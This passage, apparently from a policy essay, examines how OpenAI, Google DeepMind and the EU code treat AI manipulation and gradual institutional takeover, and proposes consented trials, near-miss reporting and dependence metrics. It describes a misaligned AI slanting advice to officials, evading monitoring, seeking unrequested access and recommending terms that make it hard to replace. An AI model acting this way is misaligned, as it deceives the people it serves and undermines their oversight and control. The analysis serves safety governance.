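OpenAI says persuasion does not fit these criteria, but does not specify which ones it fails. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. In the meantime, it bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations.

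Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to respond but denies that this excuses OpenAI. He points out that the old framework's highest level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, which is hard to imagine being safe.

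An institutional takeover would also fit the criteria badly. It would meet the fifth condition, because people couldn't undo it, but it might kill nobody and even make people richer. The second condition requires a test, so OpenAI can't formally track a danger that nobody knows how to measure, however serious it is.

OpenAI keeps a separate list of capabilities that need more research, including a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. But the definition of this capability also requires the model to commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, so an AI that ran Elmwood lawfully would not meet it. Persuasion is not on this list either.

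The framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rewrite was under way in August 2026. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the highest danger level for hacking.

Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), keeps the level but calls it exploratory.

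Google DeepMind recommends protecting such a model against theft, but not with measures that would greatly slow innovation, because it expects the harm to come relatively slowly and thinks society could defend itself. This is reasonable for a propaganda campaign, which journalists can expose and opponents can answer. It is less reassuring for an AI that works through institutions, because slow harm gives people more time to become dependent on it, and because it would be trying to influence the courts, newspapers and officials that make up society's defences.

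Google DeepMind's manipulation level covers only misuse by people. The company deals with misaligned models separately, mainly by checking whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. Each approach would only partly cover a misaligned model that slanted its advice to ministers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, also calls the oversight-evasion level vague, because it is not clear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

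The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats manipulation as a major risk. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A sample safety framework by METR, which tests AI models, lists harmful manipulation among the four main risks that a company following the code would assess, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The code's definition of manipulation includes attempts to influence important decision-makers as well as whole populations, so it comes closer than either company's framework to covering the danger of an AI adviser.

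In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the European code and a Californian law. It covers harmful manipulation again, but without the levels of danger that OpenAI sets for the other three risks. OpenAI says that it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation, and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

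Monitoring is a fair response to the difficulty of testing, but it has limits too. OpenAI can see what its model tells a minister, but it can't see whether the minister still knows how to decide without it. The document also defines the risks it covers partly by the harm from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An AI that gained control over ten years might never cause an incident that large.

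### Adding up component skills

Developers could reply that they don't need to test a whole takeover. It would require skills such as earning money, managing people, persuading officials and avoiding detection. Each is easier to test than the whole, so developers could measure them separately and combine the results into an estimate of the risk. OpenAI's levels for loss of control are a rough version of this. At the highest level, a model outperforms leading experts on complex projects, evades monitoring, and can acquire resources while people try to stop it.

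Test results for separate skills are hard to combine into an estimate of whether a takeover would succeed. Suppose a takeover needs five skills, and tests suggest that a model has an 80 per cent chance of performing well enough at each. If the chances are independent, it has about a 33 per cent chance of managing all five. If one underlying ability determines them all, the chance is 80 per cent. Now suppose the tests are an imperfect guide to real-world performance, and the true chance for each skill could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent. Even assuming independence, the combined chance could then be anywhere from 3 to 77 per cent. None of these figures accounts for how courts, rivals and voters would respond.

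In the Google DeepMind study, a model instructed to manipulate used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as it did without those instructions, but mostly it didn't change many more minds. Measuring only tactic use, though it is an obviously relevant component of influence, would have been misleading. If counting tactics predicts so little about a single conversation, a set of component scores is unlikely to predict whether an AI could take control of a government.

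Component tests are more useful for ruling out takeover plans, because a plan can't be more likely to succeed than the least likely step it depends on. If a takeover requires a model to stick to a secret plan for a year, and the model has only a 2 per cent chance of doing so, the takeover has at most a 2 per cent chance of succeeding. Developers could be fairly relaxed about such a model even if it were very persuasive.

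This reassurance holds only if the model was trying its best in the test and nothing else can supply the missing skill. A human helper or better software might keep the plan on track. Anthropic's office shopkeeper improved greatly when it got a better stock list, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of it. Developers would therefore have to repeat the tests whenever a model gained new tools, and someone would have to argue convincingly that each skill was indispensable.

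### What could supplement the tests

A city could let researchers study how its planning office uses an AI adviser. Planners who consented might reassess a hundred old applications, knowing that the adviser would slant its advice on some of them but not which ones. Their answers wouldn't affect any real applicants, and the researchers would learn how often trained officials notice slanted advice in their own field.

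However, a trial with consent would probably understate the danger to officials who suspect nothing. People who agree to such a trial know that the adviser may mislead them, and Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning cut an AI's persuasive effect by about half. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking for consent months in advance and leaving most of the advice unaltered, so that the officials were less on their guard.

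OpenAI already collects reports of possible safety incidents from its automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. It looks for the cause and tells the authorities when the law requires it. For institutional influence, the most useful reports would cover events that had not yet done harm. Airlines learn a great deal from pilots who report near misses, and firms could similarly report an AI that opened an account nobody had asked for, sought access its job didn't require, or recommended loan terms that would make it harder to replace.

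Most such reports would describe a mistake or an agent trying to be helpful, like the vending-machine agent's board of directors. A regulator that received hundreds of them could see whether one model kept doing the same thing in different companies, which no single company could discover. But people can report only what they notice, and Ruth would not report the loan because she thinks it was good advice.

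**Measures of dependence.** Governments could also measure how much institutions depend on AI, instead of testing the model. This avoids several of the obstacles, because a ministry can't recognise a test the way a model might, and nobody has to let an AI manipulate anyone. A ministry could record how long it would take to replace each AI system, what this would cost, and how many of its staff could still do the work. Deliberate mistakes and unannounced shutdowns, like those described earlier for a tax office, would show whether the records were accurate.

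A government should also know how many of its offices rely on the same model. Competition authorities measure market concentration by squaring each firm's share and adding the results, and a government could do the same with each model's share of its ministries. If ten ministries were divided equally among five unrelated models, the score would be 0.2. If seven used one model, two used another and one used a third, it would be 0.54. A score of 1 would mean that every ministry used the same model, so a single flaw could affect them all. Models with a common origin should count as one, since they may share flaws.

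These figures would show how much power a misaligned model could gain, but not whether any model was seeking it. A government could reduce that potential gain by training staff or changing suppliers, without first proving that anything was wrong with the AI.
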